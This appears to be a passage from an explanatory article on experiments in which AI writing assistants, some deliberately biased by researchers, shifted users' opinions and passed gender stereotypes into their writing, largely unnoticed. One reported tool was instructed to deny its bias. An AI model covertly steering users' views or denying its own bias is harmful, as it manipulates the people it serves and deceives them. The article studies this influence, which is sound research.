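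An assistant's influence can be indirect. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In 462 sessions, people wrote unaided. In the rest, they used an assistant with a built-in bias for or against social media, and on average took about 31% of their text from it. The assistant also influenced the rest of their text. For example, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness than unaided writers did. In separate interviews with 19 people, some described rejecting a suggestion and then arguing against it, so they still wrote about the subject it raised. Participants generally felt in control because they could change anything.

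Counting accepted words would miss this kind of influence, and counting how often essays and suggestions share a subject could exaggerate it. The assistant bases its suggestions on the text so far, so someone already writing about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids both problems.

### Designing the experiment

To test a letter-writing tool, a researcher could randomly assign people to write without a tool, with a neutral tool or with a deliberately biased one. Everyone works from the same notes, except that half the notes describe a woman and half describe a man. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in skill, opinions and effort only by chance.

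Comparing the neutral-tool group with the no-tool group shows how the neutral tool affects people's writing. Comparing the biased-tool group with the neutral-tool group isolates the effect of the bias, because both groups get ready-made sentences through the same interface.

The researcher first has to run a matched-input audit to check that the biased tool is biased and the neutral one is not. Otherwise, finding no difference could mean either that people resisted the bias or that the tool had none. The tool also has to stay the same throughout the experiment. *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of reasoning after AI use, pinned one model version, fixed its sampling settings, and logged every prompt and response.

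For a tool that makes suggestions, researchers should log each suggestion, what the writer did with it, and any later edits. Scorers then rate the finished texts without knowing which group wrote them. To measure opinions, researchers survey participants before and after they write. Ideally, the first survey takes place weeks before the writing, and questions on unrelated topics disguise the purpose.

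### Biased suggestions and people's opinions

The logs that Bhat and colleagues analyzed came from a 2023 experiment that Maurice Jakesch and others ran with more than 1,500 participants. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who used a biased assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held the same opinion.

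*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this change of opinion, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool.

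On a five-point scale, people who used the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable because people chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. However, those who disagreed with the tool were probably the most likely to reject its suggestions, which would make the shift in this group look smaller than it was.

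In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Opinions again moved toward the tool's position, while the control group's opinions did not change. The tool now used GPT-4.

Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, telling people about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterward, did not reduce the shift.

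Warnings have worked in a different kind of task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors, and a warning reduced the bias they picked up from it. One possible reason is that participants could check the AI's answer against the colors of the cells in each sample, which can't be done for a question about the death penalty.

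The writing experiments measured participants' opinions only shortly after they wrote. Participants may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their survey answers to match what they had just written. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether the shift in opinion lasts.

### Stereotypes that anti-stereotypical suggestions did not remove

People accept some suggestions more often than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to finish seven short stories on a phone keyboard. Seventy-four people wrote unaided, and the other 340 saw up to three suggested next words at a time. The suggestions fit common stereotypes in some stories and contradicted them in others, which made it harder for participants to guess the purpose of the study. The software logged every word they typed, deleted, accepted or rejected.

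The table shows the share of women among characters whose gender the story made clear, calculated from the ratios that Baumler and Daumé report.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

Characters were much more likely to be women when the tool suggested women, but most were still men even when every relevant suggestion was for a woman. Part of the explanation is that, in the logs, participants writing about presidents and detectives were more likely to reject a word that would make the character a woman than one that would make the character a man.

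Baumler and Daumé also estimated what a less extreme tool would do, by drawing a straight line between the two kinds of suggestion. For the detective's partner, the line is approximately:

share of women in the stories = 8.9% + 0.333 × share of women in the suggestions

If a tool suggested women and men equally often, about 25.5% of these characters in the finished stories would therefore be women. An audit of the suggestions would find them balanced, even though about three-quarters of the characters in the stories were men. The tool would still have reduced the bias, because unaided writers made only 13% of the characters women. The 25.5% estimate is uncertain because nobody tested a mixture of suggestions. A tool that showed "he" and "she" side by side might have less effect.

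The results don't transfer directly to recommendation letters. A story writer can choose a character's gender, but Anna's manager can only choose how to describe her. Single-word suggestions also leave most of the writing to the person. A tool that drafts a whole letter could have more influence, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions affected opinions more.

### Two student experiments with different results

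Hossain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the letter tool. They had 123 university students write career plans for a fictional graduate, and assigned each student a man's or a woman's version of one of four biographies. The students worked in a lab, where they couldn't use other AI tools. Those with an AI assistant had to send it at least three prompts, but they wrote the final text themselves.

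The table shows the average share of active sentences in the students' essays about men and women, and the resulting agency gap.

| Group | Students | Essays about men | Essays about women | Agency gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.013 to 0.227 |
| Neutral tool | 41 | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | −0.054 to 0.122 |
| Biased tool | 42 | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 0.150 to 0.330 |

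Much of the tool's bias reached the students' essays. When the model wrote career plans by itself, the biased instructions raised its agency gap by 0.324 compared with the neutral ones. The gap in the students' essays was 0.210 larger with the biased tool than with the neutral one, which is about 65% of the model's increase. Because there were so few students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to all of it.

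The evidence for a difference from unaided writing is weaker. Hossain and colleagues report that the gap was significantly larger with the biased tool than without AI. The difference was 0.125, but the averages and standard deviations they report give a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.27, which includes zero. The evidence is better for the essays about women, which had a smaller share of active sentences with the biased tool than without AI (p = 0.037). More students also recommended an occupation stereotypical for the graduate's gender with the biased tool (30 of 42) than without AI (18 of 40) or with the neutral tool (16 of 41).

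Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a well-configured neutral tool may reduce stereotyping. The gap was 0.085 smaller with the neutral tool than without AI, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.23. The neutral tool also included instructions to the model not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs, so a tool without them might not reduce bias even if this one did.

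Students with the biased tool rated its influence on their career recommendations no higher than students with the neutral tool did (3.50 against 3.71 on a five-point scale). None of the 83 students who used AI reported anything unusual about its suggestions, but the question about this was optional, so some may have noticed something and left it blank.

An earlier experiment found no transfer of bias. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied 231 students who wrote reviews of business ideas in German. In a university class, 52 students received general advice on their reviews from software that was not a language model. The other 179 took part online, where they wrote unaided or chose among suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Gender bias in the reviews did not differ significantly between the four online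 groups.

The most likely explanation is that the suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. The researchers found a strong association between men's names and careers in GPT-2's internal representations of words, but not in the text it suggested. The online task, a review of a business idea about ski instruction, also gave students little reason to write about men and women differently.

The measure could have missed some stereotypes as well. For each word, it compares how often the word appears near male terms and near female terms:

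bias of a word = log (frequency near male terms / frequency near female terms)

The researchers then averaged the scores within each review. A positive score for "leader" and a negative score for "kind" could cancel out, even though together they form a familiar stereotype.

Both experiments were too small to rule out modest effects. With 40 to 50 people in each online group, Wambsganss and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Hossain and colleagues had about 20 essays for each combination of tool and gender, enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.20 in the agency gap. If essays vary as much as theirs did, detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 330 essays per combination, or roughly 1,300 to compare two tools.

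The conclusion is also limited because the tool was deliberately biased. Its instructions described men as naturally ambitious and women as naturally supportive, and told the model to deny being biased. The experiment is good evidence that strong bias can pass from a tool into people's writing, but it doesn't show how much bias an ordinary product passes on. The amount could be too small for a study of this size to detect.

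### Heavy users who selected themselves

Ordinary tools can also change what people argue. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, without any built-in bias, to use as they liked. The other 45 wrote without AI.

The researchers classified 28 of the 55 as light users, who reported generating less than 40% of their text with the model. Their chat logs were consistent with this. The other 27 were heavy users. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without access. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

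The trial randomized access to the tool, but participants decided for themselves how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more likely to let the model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. An invented example shows how this could produce a large difference even if the tool had no effect. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and in both groups 40 are undecided and will write a neutral essay whatever happens:

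| Group | People | Neutral essays | Share neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Access, heavy users | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Access, light users | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everyone with access | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Heavy users write neutral essays 50% more often than people without access, but only because more of them were undecided to begin with. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't correctly shows no effect. In the real trial, that means comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't. This would measure the effect of offering the tool, which is usually what a company needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

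Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of heavy use by dividing the effect of offering the tool by the share of heavy users, here 27 of 55, or 49%. If offering the tool raised the share of neutral essays by 10 percentage points, the estimated effect among heavy users would be about 20 points. This assumes that light use has no effect, which is doubtful because suggestions can influence people who reject them.

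A better way to study heavy use is to randomize how people use the tool. The interface can enforce the assigned use, as in one version from *Borrowed or kept?* that hid the AI panel until the participant had written down a position and a short outline. Researchers could randomly assign people to that version or to one that drafts the essay immediately, then compare the two groups in full.

### A field experiment on an ordinary product

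A provider could answer many of the remaining questions by running experiments with its own customers. It could choose at random which users get an update first. For the letter tool, half the managers might get the new version while the rest keep the old one for two months. To measure the effect of having the tool at all, the provider could instead delay the drafting feature for a random group of new customers.

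The provider should randomize managers rather than letters, because seeing one version may change how a manager writes later letters. If colleagues share letters or templates, randomizing whole teams is safer. Analysts should keep every manager in their assigned group, including those who stop using the tool, and resample managers or teams when calculating confidence intervals.

The main outcome should be the letter the manager sends. Unlike Anna and Adam, the real employees will not be matched pairs, so the agency gap in one group could reflect differences in their jobs. Random assignment makes those differences similar in both groups, on average, so the effect of the update is the gap in the new-version group minus the gap in the old-version group. The provider should also count unsupported claims and facts that the manager removed from the draft. User ratings are not enough, since heavy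 users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study were satisfied with essays that they felt were not in their own voice.

Consent is harder to handle than in a lab. Managers who know the study is about gender may write more carefully than usual. Hossain and colleagues dealt with this by telling students that the study was about writing with and without AI. Afterward, they explained the biased tool and let students withdraw their data. Students who didn't want to take part could earn the same credit with another assignment. A provider could tell managers that it is comparing versions of the tool and analyzing their letters, and disclose the focus on gender at the end. Managers who decline should keep the ordinary tool, and their employer should not learn who declined.

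However, explaining the bias afterward may not undo its effects. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, telling people about the bias immediately after they wrote did not reverse the shift in their opinions. Anna could also lose a job because of a biased letter, without ever knowing about the experiment. A provider should therefore never give customers a deliberately biased version. It should test only versions it has good reason to think are safe to release, and decide in advance what result would stop the trial.

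Privacy is a concern for the people described in the letters as well as for those who write them. The notes may contain health or disciplinary details about employees who never agreed to take part, so the provider needs a lawful basis for using them and should ask for the employees' permission where it can. Detailed logs reveal more than finished letters because they include sentences the manager deleted. The provider can reduce the risk by scoring the text automatically inside the customer's own systems and keeping only the scores, the assigned version and a coded identifier for each manager. If people have to read some letters to check the scoring, the provider should first remove names and identifying details, limit who can see the letters, and delete them on a fixed date.
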